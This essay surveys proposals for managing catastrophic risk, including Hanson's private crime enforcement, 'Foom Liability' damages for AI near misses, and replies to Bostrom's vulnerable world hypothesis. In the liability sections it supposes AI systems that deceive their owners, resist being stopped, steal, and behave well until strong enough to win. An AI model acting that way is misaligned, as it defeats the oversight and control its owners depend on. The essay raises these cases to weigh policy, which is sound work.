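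None of this would restrain an AI stronger than all others combined, because it would have no later coalition to fear. Another reader of the 2009 post said that any shared law must therefore include ways to prevent centralized power. Hanson was less worried about this, for the reasons he had given Yudkowsky in 2008.

### Crime insurance and bounty hunters

Hanson's most detailed legal proposal is a version of private law, in which competing private parties supply insurance and enforcement. It is less radical than Caplan's anarcho-capitalism, since in Overcoming Bias' *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, Hanson leaves legislatures to define crimes and courts to decide guilt. Fines would become the official punishment for almost every crime, and everyone would have to carry at least a few million dollars of insurance to cover them. Private bounty hunters would replace police and prosecutors,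 and the state would pay them for each conviction they won.

Hanson thinks police officers often hide one another's crimes because they all work for the same organization, whereas bounty hunters could make money by exposing a rival's crimes. He made this argument earlier in *Expand Bounty Hunting*, also on Overcoming Bias, where he quoted a newspaper report on commercial bail companies in the United States. Their clients were more likely than other released defendants to appear in court, though this may be partly because the companies chose their clients carefully.

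*Who Vouches For You?*, a short version of the proposal posted on Overcoming Bias, explains that after paying a client's fine, the insurer would punish the client under a contract they had both signed. A client could get a lower premium by agreeing to prison or even torture if convicted, by accepting a curfew or an ankle bracelet, or by letting the insurer read his emails. Friends could also agree to share the punishment if one of them committed a crime.

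Suppose that a burglary does $10,000 of harm, including the cost of investigating it, and that hunters catch one burglar in four. A fine of $40,000 makes the average payment per burglary equal to the harm. The hunter might get $20,000 of the fine and the victim the rest. If a client has a 5 per cent chance of committing one burglary in the coming year, his insurer expects to pay 0.05 × 0.25 × $40,000, or $500. If an ankle bracelet costs $150 a year and cuts that chance to 1 per cent, the expected fine falls to $100. The insurer can then pay for the bracelet and lower the premium from $500 to $250.

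But the bracelet might also help to convict him. If it raised the chance of catching him to one in two, the insurer's expected payment would double to $200. A reader pointed out that this would give insurers a reason to avoid collecting evidence. In his slides *Privatizing Crime Detecting & Enforcing*, Hanson proposes lowering the fine for people who are easier to catch. A burglar with an even chance of being caught would owe $20,000, which would bring the expected payment back to $100. To measure how much privacy helps criminals, Hanson suggests that everyone keep private records for perhaps ten years and that the state sometimes force a randomly selected region to the lowest level of privacy, which many libertarians would object to.

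If the state paid a bounty of $50,000 for a crime with a $40,000 fine, an insurer and a hunter could arrange a burglary and share the $10,000 difference. Hanson would therefore keep the bounty close to the fine. People nobody wanted to insure might have to live in a remote logging camp unless taxpayers subsidized their premiums. One reader objected that this treated freedom from forced labour as a favour to the poor.

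In the em economy, each clan could insure its own members. If each of a million copies had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $40,000 fine in a year, the clan would expect to pay $4 million in fines, or $4 per copy. But copies of one mind may all give in to the same temptation. If a tenth of them did and hunters caught them all, the clan would owe $4 billion. *Rules*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, predicts that ems will want strong enforcement because fierce competition rewards cheats whenever enforcement is weak. A police officer could make a short-lived copy of himself to read a suspect's private files. The copy would report only whether it had found a crime, and then end.

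Crime insurance would be much less effective against mass murder than against burglary. If an engineered plague killed a million people, the harm would be $10 trillion at $10 million a life. An insurer that had promised to cover $5 million would pay one two-millionth of that, so it would have some reason to watch a client who bought dangerous equipment, but much less than the danger warranted. A fine also would not deter someone who meant to die in the plague.

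A government could also use this system to control everyone. It could order bounty hunters to look for dissidents, using private records that would already exist. Hanson proposes strict antitrust rules to stop bounty hunters from conspiring to create a police state, but the state would have to enforce those rules, and his proposal offers no similar protection against the state itself.

### Damages for near misses

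In 2023, when others were calling for a pause in AI development, Hanson offered a compromise in *Foom Liability*, published on Overcoming Bias. He thought a runaway AI unlikely but wanted a policy that would impose little burden if he was right and help a lot if he was wrong. An AI would have to do many unusual things to escape its owners and kill everyone, so he expected many accidents in which an AI did only some of them. Making owners pay heavily for those near misses would also give them a reason to prevent the worst case.

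Owners would face strict liability, which means they would pay for the harm even if they had been careful. Courts already apply this rule to people who use dynamite or keep tigers, because it is hard to say how much care is enough. The damages would be

D = (M + H) × F^N

where H is the harm to the victims, and M and F are numbers for lawmakers to choose, with M above 0 and F above 1. N counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm: the AI was improving itself, acted as an agent, could do a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, had negligent owners, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control of itself, or stole from others.

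The table applies the formula to two invented accidents, each of which does $4 million of harm. M is $1 million.

| Accident | N | Damages if F = 2 | Damages if F = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent that its owner failed to monitor deletes a company's records | 2 | $20 million | $80 million |
| A self-improving agent with a wide range of abilities deceives its owners, resists their attempts to stop it and steals from other companies | 6 | $320 million | $20.5 billion |

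Even if the second accident had done almost no harm, the owner would owe about $64 million with F at 2. Hanson later added that victims should receive little more than D and that the rest should go to a much broader group. He may have meant to write H, since D is already the whole of the damages in his formula and a victim who received 64 times his loss might welcome an accident.

Hanson hoped that people who disagreed about the danger could agree on a formula like this and argue only about M and F. But doubling F multiplies the damages in the second accident by 64, so the original disagreement would largely become an argument about F. *Foom Liability*, a reply on LessWrong, says its author first saw the proposal as almost a total ban on human-level AI. On reflection, the author preferred it to any likely pause or ban, and wanted the most ambitious AI companies to carry insurance against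 $10 billion to $100 billion of damages.

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a similar plan in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). He would change the law so that people can sue AI companies over disasters that come close to catastrophe. Plaintiffs need evidence, which the company may be hiding. The essay series Extinction Bounties takes up Hanson's idea of paying informers, and cites American programmes that reward whistleblowers who expose fraud.

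Yudkowsky said he could see Hanson's rule helping if it applied worldwide. That is a large condition, because a company facing huge damages in one country could avoid even a good law by moving to another. Countries could agree to impose the same liability, but they would need some way to deal with any country that refused.

### Harms too large to pay for

Courts cannot collect damages after everyone is dead, so Hanson wants to punish near misses. This works only if near misses happen before a catastrophe and people notice them. A cunning AI that expected to lose might behave well until it was strong enough to win. Until then, its owners would have no accidents to pay for and little warning.

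Liability is also limited by what anyone can pay. At $10 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people would cost $80,000 trillion, several hundred times what the world produces in a year. If there were 100 near misses for every extinction, the damages for each near miss would have to be $800 trillion to make the owner take the full danger into account.

The problem arises with much smaller harms too. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose only what it is worth, so its own expected loss is $100 million. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the risk. Compulsory insurance for $100 billion would raise the expected payment to $1 billion, a tenth of the expected harm. *Tort Law in a World of Scarce Compensatory Resources*, an article in the *Michigan Law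 Review*, argues that people's limited ability to pay has shaped all of tort law and explains why people usually owe damages only if they were negligent.

Another idea is to make AI systems themselves liable. The law professor Yonathan Arbel and his co-authors suggest corporations that humans own but AI systems run. Arbel (2026) expects the AI systems to avoid behaviour that would lose the corporation's property in court, because they need that property for their own goals. This could discipline an AI that needed the property, but it would not stop one that could take whatever it wanted.

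### Cooperation without a ruler

*Gaming the Future*, a book by Allison Duettmann, Christine Peterson and Mark Miller, makes a broader case for keeping power divided. In *Skim the Manual*, a chapter posted on LessWrong, Duettmann (2025) argues that people can build complex forms of cooperation from voluntary agreements, but that they need some shared rule nobody wants to upset. Her example is the US Constitution. Neither political side thinks it is ideal, but both fear what might replace it if they opened it to revision.

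Duettmann wants people to make decisions at the smallest scale that works and to belong to many overlapping communities so that none has too much power over them. Swiss villagers, for example, have long shared streams in return for a few days of maintenance work a year. But she notes that those villages are small and that mountains keep outsiders away. The world as a whole can't expel a member who breaks the rules.

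For conflicts between states, she recommends coalitions that form against any member whose power threatens the others. Her model is the Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648 and gave two outside powers a duty to defend the settlement. She names them as Spain and France, but they were France and Sweden. The example is less encouraging than she suggests, because Louis XIV's France soon began taking territory from the Holy Roman Empire, whose constitution it was supposed to protect. Other countries formed a coalition against him, but stopping him took years of war, which would be a terrible way to restore the balance between countries with weapons that could kill everyone.

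Voluntary cooperation may also be slow. One reader, Nathan Helm-Burger, thought a system of voluntary contracts might be humanity's best hope, but worried that too few people would join in time. He suggested using AI to explain the contracts to each person. That might persuade people who misunderstood the offer, but not a government that expected to gain by refusing it.

### What national governments could already justify

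Private markets will probably supply too little protection even if all these schemes work. Someone who buys a refuge ticket pays for his own chance of survival, but everyone who might be born later benefits without paying. Hanson admits that ticket sales would not cover a refuge's costs and that somebody would have to subsidize it.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already gives national governments good reason to spend much more on protection. Governments use this analysis for matters such as road safety, putting a money value on reducing citizens' risk of death. Shulman and Thornley conclude that the United States should spend far more on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, even if it counts only the Americans alive today. They avoid relying on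 the value of all future generations because that argument could demand sacrifices that voters would never accept.

Free-riding need not prevent action if one large country gains enough by itself, which supports Somin's view that a few major powers can deal with many global problems. As a rough example, suppose that a programme lowers the chance of everyone dying in the next decade by 0.1 percentage points. Among 340 million Americans, that would save 340,000 lives on average, worth $3.4 trillion at $10 million each. If the programme cost $300 billion, the United States would gain far more than it spent, even though it would get only about 4 per cent of the world's benefit. Iceland, with about 400,000 people, would gain about $4 billion and would never pay for the programme alone.

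The weak point is the 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk. Hanson warns in his chapter that large disasters are too rare for anyone to build a track record in preventing them. An agency could therefore claim to have reduced the risk without doing anything useful, and public choice theory suggests that it would be tempted to do so.

Refuges look less worthwhile by this method because they save so few of the people now alive. Hanson found a shelter design that would cost just under $14,000 per person per year. If it had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of saving its occupants, each place would be worth $10,000 a year. Shulman and Thornley would also count what citizens are willing to pay out of concern for humanity's future. If every American gave $1 a year, that would pay for about 24,000 places, far more than the 100 people Hanson thought necessary.

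National spending works best on protection a country can buy for itself, such as vaccines, detectors and shelters. It does not stop another country from building a dangerous weapon. In the arms race described at the start, a better estimate of the danger would lead a country to hold back only if the expected gain from restraint then exceeded the military advantage it would give up.

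## Replies to Bostrom's vulnerable world paper, from 2018

In a paper released in November 2018 and published a year later in *Global Policy*, Bostrom examined the possibility of a weapon that anyone could make at home. Liability rules and national defences would do little about such a weapon. Critics of centralized power have been responding to the paper since its release.

### The urn and the easy bomb

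*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than particularly careful technology policy.

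Bostrom's main example changes the history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Bostrom supposes instead that a battery, some glass and a metal object would have been enough.

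Szilard would want to keep this secret, but he couldn't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If the US government closed every physics department, the expelled students would try to guess the reason, and foreign scientists would find the method anyway. After a few cities were destroyed, governments might confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes, and execute people on the spot for having the wrong materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb.

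### What the hypothesis claims

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Fifteen per cent is about 1.2 billion people today. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza together killed less than half that share.

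Three features define the semi-anarchic default condition. First, states have a limited capacity for preventive policing, the surveillance and interception needed to stop almost any individual or small group before it acts. Second, the world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when states' vital security interests are at stake. Third, people's motives vary widely. Many people and governments act largely from self-interest, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

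He describes four ways in which a world like this could be vulnerable.

| Bostrom's label | What goes wrong | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1, "easy nukes" | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Preventive policing in every country |
| Type 2a, "safe first strike" | Powerful states have strong incentives to use a devastating weapon | Global governance |
| Type 2b, "worse global warming" | Huge numbers of people gain from slightly harmful acts that add up to a disaster | Global governance that makes every state regulate its people |
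| Type 0, "surprising strangelets" | A technology that seems worth using has a hidden and fatal flaw | More caution, if everyone shows it |

The last label refers to a physics experiment that unexpectedly turns the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Experts think the chance of this is negligible, but they can miscalculate. Before an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Scientists on the wartime bomb project had earlier calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and Bostrom thinks we were lucky that they got it right.

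A weapon can create a Type 1 vulnerability without being very easy to make, if it is destructive enough. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But Bostrom would expect civilization to last only a few years if the same effort produced a germ that could kill billions, because a single success would be enough.

Bostrom regards it as an open question whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, though he thinks nobody should be at all confident that it is false.

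### Why Bostrom turns to policing and world governance

Bostrom considers milder remedies first. Ending technological development would require people everywhere to stop inventing things, and he would count the resulting stagnation as an existential catastrophe. He has more hope for "differential technological development", slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This could buy time, but it would not be enough if destroying things remained much easier than protecting them.

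Reducing the number of people who want to cause mass destruction would help surprisingly little. Suppose there are 10,000 such people, and the number needed to devastate civilization is somewhere between 1 and 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. If half of them changed their minds, the remaining 5,000 would still be enough in about 92 per cent of cases. Bostrom estimates that halving their number would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

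The remaining options are preventive policing within states and effective governance over those states. Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. Cameras and microphones on the tag send encrypted recordings to computers that look for suspicious behaviour. If the computers detect any, a "freedom officer" watches the recording and can send a drone or a police unit. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names on purpose. At $140 per person per year, tagging eight billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion a year.

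Police would need to be extraordinarily reliable. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, and one in a million would be 8,000 people worldwide. If all 8,000 tried to release a germ, and one success were enough, police would have a 99 per cent chance of stopping them all only if each had no more than about a 1 in 800,000 chance of getting through. If the system also wrongly flagged one person in 10,000, it would flag 800,000 innocent people, or 100 for every plotter. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for each plotter.

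Every country would have to take part, since one that refused could become a base for attackers. Bostrom writes that a government that rejected the necessary surveillance out of respect for its citizens' privacy would be like a failed state that shelters pirates. He says the authority over governments could be one superpower strong enough to impose protective measures on everyone else, since his hypothesis doesn't require a democratic federation.

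Bostrom doubts that governments would have time to respond if they waited until a specific danger appeared. Someone might work out how to misuse a published laboratory result within days, while a surveillance system would take years to build. The United States and the Soviet Union knew they were in danger during the Cold War, yet decades of negotiation achieved only limited disarmament. Bostrom suggests that governments could build the surveillance system in advance and leave most of it switched off.

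Bostrom concedes that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government would only have to switch it on. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, help an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people bland and cautious. Bostrom repeats his earlier warning that a bad world government would have no rivals to correct it, so political progress might end if a harmful ideology or special interest captured it. A world government might also seem less legitimate than a national one and drift further from the public interest. Caplan had raised much the same fears in 2008.

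Bostrom mentions some safeguards, such as requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone can use the system. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one in a crisis. But he concludes only that the hypothesis gives a "pro tanto" reason for stronger policing and governance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. The strength of this reason depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true, and he does not say that the benefits outweigh the dangers.

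### Hanson asks for data

Hanson replied within days in a blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He calls himself a big fan of Bostrom but complains that Bostrom keeps finding future problems that more governance could solve. Bostrom had said little about the disadvantages of governance because he considered them well known. Hanson thinks that someone who looks for new advantages in the distant future should look just as hard for new disadvantages. He has suggested, for example, that a world government might lead humanity into collective suicide.

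Hanson also questioned the popular belief that technology was making small groups more dangerous. People in the technology industry were warning about guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking and financial crashes, but he said he had yet to see a data series that showed such a trend for any of these harms.

He later added two comments that supported his doubts. The technology writer Kevin Kelly had claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. Bostrom's colleague Anders Sandberg had looked at a historical index of how deadly weapons are, which rose faster and faster until the hydrogen bomb. But an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon were about equally deadly per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small groups could do.

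Kelly's claim seems too strong. In 2015 an airline co-pilot deliberately crashed his plane and killed the other 149 people on board, although an arsonist in a crowded ancient city might have killed as many. A reader of Hanson's post pointed out that measuring deadliness per dollar is problematic because someone who steals a weapon doesn't pay what it cost to build.

Hanson's demand is a fair reply to anyone who claims that there is already a trend, but a weaker reply to Bostrom, who is worried about a sudden discovery. Someone who charted the deadliest single bombs in 1944 would not have foreseen Hiroshima. Hanson's own figures also suggest that a trend would be hard to see. In his 2008 chapter, terrorist attacks that were ten times deadlier were about 25 times rarer. If 100 attacks a year killed at least ten people, four would kill at least 100. An attack that killed at least 1,000 would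 come about every six years, and one that killed at least 10,000 about every 156 years. If attacks in that last group became twice as likely, they would still come only about every 78 years, so the change could go unnoticed for generations.

Hanson makes another argument that doesn't depend on the data. He worries that plans made for unlikely disasters will work badly in ordinary situations, just as lawyers warn that "bad cases make bad law" because a rule written for an extreme case may work badly in ordinary ones. It may be very hard to weigh an extreme story that favours more governance against one that favours less, and he thinks existing governments handle such stories especially badly. He would rather prioritize improving how governments make decisions, so that stronger governance would do more good and less harm. But better decisions would not help much if a government had no means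 of stopping an attack it foresaw.

### Tabarrok on antidotes

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technological progress, replied at greater length in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, which he entered in an essay contest in 2022. He argues that political liberty and rapid technological progress can both reduce the risk of catastrophe, even if Bostrom's urn contains black balls.

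Tabarrok first argues that antidotes such as cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or genetic improvements to the immune system might stop a biological attack, just as surveillance of laboratories might. If every black ball has at least one antidote, he argues, people should draw balls as widely and quickly as possible, because drawing several at once gives them some chance of getting the black ball and its antidote together.

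Drawing more balls at once helps only a little in a simple example. Suppose that 100 inventions remain, including one black ball and its only antidote. If people draw them one at a time in random order, the black ball comes before the antidote half the time. If they draw ten at a time, the chance falls only to about 45 per cent. They would have to draw 50 at a time to bring it down to about 25 per cent.

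Faster research can improve the world's chance of surviving until an antidote to a black ball arrives. Suppose the antidote would normally arrive 20 years after the black ball, and the chance of disaster is 2 per cent in each year of waiting. The world then has a 67 per cent chance of surviving the wait. If research went twice as fast, the wait would be 10 years and the chance of survival would be 82 per cent.

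Readers of the essay objected that discovering an antidote does not put it in use everywhere. An attacker needs to use a weapon only once, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people. Tabarrok answered that he would count something as an antidote only if it were cheap and powerful enough to counter the black ball when both arrived together. This definition answers the objection but assumes that such antidotes exist, and Bostrom was partly concerned about weapons for which they might never exist.

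### Tabarrok on the danger from states

Tabarrok's other argument is much closer to Caplan's. He points out that states caused the man-made events that came nearest to Bostrom's threshold. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 per cent of humanity. By Tabarrok's figures, the Thirty Years' War killed nearly half the population of the Holy Roman Empire. Like Caplan, he cites the mass killings in Communist China and the Soviet Union. He says the Khmer Rouge executed nearly a fifth of Cambodians, though many of the victims died of hunger and disease.

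Some of these deaths came from wars between states, which a world state might prevent. Many others came from governments killing or starving their own people. A world state would have the same means to do this, with no foreign army to stop it. But states have killed the most people partly because they have had by far the most power. The historical record is good evidence of what governments do with power, but weak evidence of what a small group would do with a weapon that no small group has ever had.

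Tabarrok argues that a world state would be dangerous even if its leaders sincerely wanted to prevent catastrophe. They could not prevent it if they lost power, so they would have reason to crush dissent and blame unpopular groups for their failures. They might also hold back harmless technology, since a new industry can create rich people who demand political influence, as merchants and industrialists did under Europe's old landowning elites. And they would want powerful weapons. Bostrom suggests that a world authority might keep a nuclear arsenal in case someone tried to break away, and the Panopticon would need AI that watched everyone. Tabarrok expects such a state to search the urn for more black balls that could help it stay in control.

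He also doubts that a world state would use its power to solve the problems Bostrom describes. Many governments could tax pollution today, but they subsidize fuel and farming instead, because a small group gains a lot and everyone else loses too little to protest. A larger state might be worse. An $8 billion subsidy costs each American about $24, but spread across the world's population it would cost each person only $1, so even fewer people would oppose it.

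Regulation can also hold back peaceful uses of a technology more than military ones. Laser enrichment of uranium could make both nuclear power and nuclear weapons cheaper. Tabarrok argues that if governments banned it, companies such as GE and Hitachi would obey, but North Korea might not. This is a good argument against rules that countries can ignore, but Bostrom could use it to argue for a world authority that can enforce them.

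Several readers thought Tabarrok had overstated Bostrom's position. He had written that, in Bostrom's view, even a small belief in the hypothesis requires constant surveillance of everyone on Earth. One reader replied that Bostrom says this about a particular case, a germ so powerful that a single malicious use could kill billions. Bostrom also discusses the dangers of surveillance and makes no overall recommendation. Tabarrok admitted his language had been a little sloppy. He still thought the narrower claim was wrong, because vaccines might stop the germ and a government with total surveillance might not bother to stop it.

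The reader answered that a germ vaccines could stop would not be a black ball. That is correct under Bostrom's definitions, but it leaves open whether any real germ would be a black ball. Another reader suggested that strong surveillance might be needed only during a dangerous period. Tabarrok replied that nobody has a reliable way to take such powers back, which is a problem for Bostrom's standby system too.

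Tabarrok and Bostrom disagree less about what to do now. Tabarrok accepts that international monitoring has restrained nuclear weapons and that moderately more policing of risky technologies could do some good. Bostrom recommends starting with limited measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories and closer tracking of biological equipment. But he warns that these protect against only some dangers, perhaps temporarily, and that only much stronger policing and governance would give general protection.

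### Nielsen on surveillance with guarantees

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen takes the hypothesis more seriously than Hanson or Tabarrok does, but is very reluctant to accept Bostrom's remedy. He contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that the capabilities Bostrom fears are extremely unlikely to appear even if governance stays as it is. Nielsen implicitly believed this for most of his life, and now thinks many technology enthusiasts assume it without argument.

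Nielsen mainly asks whether there are "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap instructions for causing immense destruction. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, and once they understood enough chemistry, somebody could set the whole surface alight. Nielsen hasn't done the detailed calculations for this planet, but he uses it to illustrate how a civilization could live with such a danger for a long time without suspecting it.

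Nielsen doesn't think anyone can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns all possible future technologies and the danger of each depends on what else exists. Fire, for example, is less dangerous in a city with fire engines and building codes. Evidence can still make the hypothesis more or less plausible, and Nielsen thinks the discoveries of the past hundred years should make people doubt that the world is friendly. If he is right, the data series Hanson asked for could inform the debate without settling it.

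Nielsen asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while protecting liberty and privacy at least as well as they are protected today. By "provably" he means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere. Past surveillance agencies had little outside oversight, rarely divided the work among people with different motives, and often had no competition, which he finds encouraging because it leaves designers obvious improvements to try. He also observes that Apple knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about the average citizen, yet seems to have done little harm.

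Apple is a doubtful model for a world authority because it has no police force and its customers can buy another phone. Nielsen acknowledges that surveillance tends towards monopoly, which makes competition between surveillance agencies hard to maintain. His proposal is more a research programme than a finished design, and it would have to solve the problem Tabarrok raised, that whoever runs the system may later remove the safeguards.

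### Buterin's preference for defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would rather make attacks less effective than watch everyone who might attempt one. He set out his view in late 2023 in a long essay, "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) describes as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but worries that superintelligent AI could kill people or permanently take away their power. In a passage quoted by Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, he also objects to proposed solutions that give a small group "extreme and opaque power" and hope that it will use that power wisely.

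Buterin calls his alternative "d/acc". In *d/acc* (2025), a follow-up to the essay, he says the term stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Unlike Tabarrok, who wants technology in general to advance quickly, Buterin wants people to concentrate on technology that helps them defend themselves.

Clean indoor air is an example of how this could work without surveillance. Suppose each person with a new disease infects three others, and filters and ventilation prevent 70 per cent of infections. Each person then infects 0.9 others on average, and the outbreak dies out, whoever started it. But if each person would otherwise infect ten others, the same measures reduce this only to three, and the disease keeps spreading.

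Bostrom had already recommended speeding up protective technology, and his objection that some weapons may have no adequate defence still applies. Nielsen adds that neither Buterin nor Bostrom explains how to make defence profitable when much of its benefit goes to people who don't pay for it. Nielsen suggests new ways of financing such goods, and perhaps a tax on dangerous AI.

Buterin's approach has brought him close to the economists who distrust central control. Buterin, Hanson and Eli Dourado (2024) discussed it in the *d/acc closing panel* at Devcon, a conference for Ethereum developers. The day's programme covered defence against disease, computer security, decentralized AI and ways to help people judge what is true.

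Even Buterin has a centralized fallback. He would start with liability rules for AI and, if these were not enough, support a "soft pause" on the world's most powerful computing hardware. According to Bitcoinist, the specialized chips would need signatures every week from multiple international bodies. Withholding them could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. This would require much less surveillance than making everyone wear a camera, and no single body could keep the chips running. But governments would have to agree on the bodies, make chip manufacturers cooperate and deal with any country that built its own chips. Buterin's fallback would supply part of the global governance that Bostrom says the world lacks, but only for AI.

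### What the newer evidence measures

Some researchers have since begun to measure whether AI gives people new destructive abilities. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which tracks the length of the cyber tasks that AI systems can complete without help, measured by how long a skilled person would take. The newest systems were ahead of the earlier trend. The institute also looked at similar measurements that METR, an AI research organization, had made for software tasks. The length of task AI could complete 80 per cent of the time was doubling about every 4.2 months, or growing about sevenfold a year.

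This is the kind of rising trend that Hanson said nobody had shown him, but it measures ability rather than damage. A small group with such a system might break into computers it couldn't before, but the owners of those computers could use a similar system to find and repair the weaknesses first. To answer Hanson directly, researchers would have to show that the losses small groups cause each year are rising. Even a large rise in financial losses would be far less harmful than the deaths of 1.2 billion people.

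*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomized trial published in 2026, tested whether AI could teach beginners the laboratory skills needed to make a virus. The researchers gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that together resembled this work. Some could use AI chatbots and the internet, while the others could use only the internet. About 5 per cent of the people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of those without it. More people with AI succeeded at growing cells, 69 per cent compared with 55 per cent, but a gap of that size could be due to chance.

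The result is mildly reassuring about the AI systems of mid-2025. But only four or five people in each group completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Later systems are also more capable. The participants were beginners working on safe substitutes. A trained biologist might get more help from AI, and someone who completed every task would still have to obtain a dangerous virus and find a way to spread it.

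## How a world government could end civilization: Hanson's arguments since 2018

Caplan opposed moves towards world government because he feared stable totalitarianism. Hanson's later posts describe dangers that could arise without a tyrant. A world government could choose to end civilization, decay until it no longer worked, forbid anyone to leave the solar system, or pursue a bad goal very competently with its people's approval.

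### Staying sane every month

Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *World Government Risks Collective Suicide* begins with a person whose mood changes every month and who dies in any month when the mood turns suicidal. To live 83 years, that person needs about 1,000 safe months. At a monthly risk of 0.1 per cent, the chance of living that long is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance, the monthly risk would have to be about 1 in 9,500.

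Hanson wants civilization to last for trillions of years, and he expects moods to change more and more often. Even if they changed only once a year, an even chance of lasting a trillion years would require an annual risk below about 1 in 1.4 trillion. If one of many governments goes mad, the others can carry on, but under a world government everyone depends on the same decision-maker staying sane.

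One of Hanson's readers pointed out that most historical mass suicides followed a lost battle. In Guadeloupe in 1802, for example, former slaves blew themselves up with their own gunpowder as French troops closed in. A world government would have no foreign army to lose to, though it could lose a civil war. Another reader mentioned the Xhosa of southern Africa, many of whom killed their cattle in 1856 and 1857 because of a prophecy. Tens of thousands starved, but the movement did not spread to other peoples, and a minority of the Xhosa refused to join it. Hanson hopes that keeping the world divided would provide roughly this kind of protection.

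One reader replied that constitutions already guard against sudden moods. In the United States, a new mood might have to last four years before its supporters controlled Congress. If a suicidal mood began in 0.1 per cent of months and had a 90 per cent chance of lasting each further month, fewer than 1 in 100 such moods would last the 48 months needed before the government could act on them. That delay would raise the chance of surviving 1,000 months from 37 per cent to more than 99 per cent.

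Over a million years, though, the chance of survival would be close to zero. Another reader got a similar result by applying the individual suicide rate, about 13 in 100,000 a year, to the whole world. It would have a 98.7 per cent chance of lasting a century but only a 26 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years. Any constant risk would eventually end civilization, but a risk that falls fast enough might not. For example, a risk that starts at 1 per cent a century and halves every century adds up to only about 2 per cent over all of time. So Hanson's argument depends on the risk not falling fast enough, and he has no data on that, because there has never been a world government.

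A suicidal ruler also needs people to carry out the orders. In March 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's factories, bridges and railways, but officials such as his armaments minister, Albert Speer, largely prevented it. A government that relied on machines instead of officials would lose this protection.

Other readers thought a world government would reduce the danger. One argued that war between states is the main cause of mass destruction, so abolishing separate states should make collective suicide less likely, just as a person at risk of suicide is safer without a gun. A world government would also have less need for missiles ready to launch immediately, since it would have no foreign enemy to deter. Someone answered that killing everyone would take detailed monitoring and control. A world government would disarm its rivals but arm the forces that enforced its decisions.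 Another comment was that Hanson doesn't seem to believe that several governments can already destroy humanity.

### One power or ten

That belief matters a great deal. Suppose ten powers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of disaster per century. If a disaster stays inside the power where it starts, the chance that all ten fail in the same century is 0.01^10, or 1 in 100 billion billion. But if a disaster in any one of them destroys everyone, the risk is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6 per cent. A single world government with the same 1 per cent risk is far more dangerous than ten powers whose disasters stay contained, but much safer than ten powers whose disasters spread.

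In practice the ten powers' risks would not be independent, because the powers might copy the same bad policy or rely on the same faulty technology. In the table, part of each power's 1 per cent risk is assumed to come from a shared cause that strikes all ten at once.

| Part of each power's risk that comes from a shared cause | Risk to everyone if other disasters stay inside one power | Risk to everyone if any disaster spreads |
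|---|---|---|
| None | Almost zero | 9.6% |
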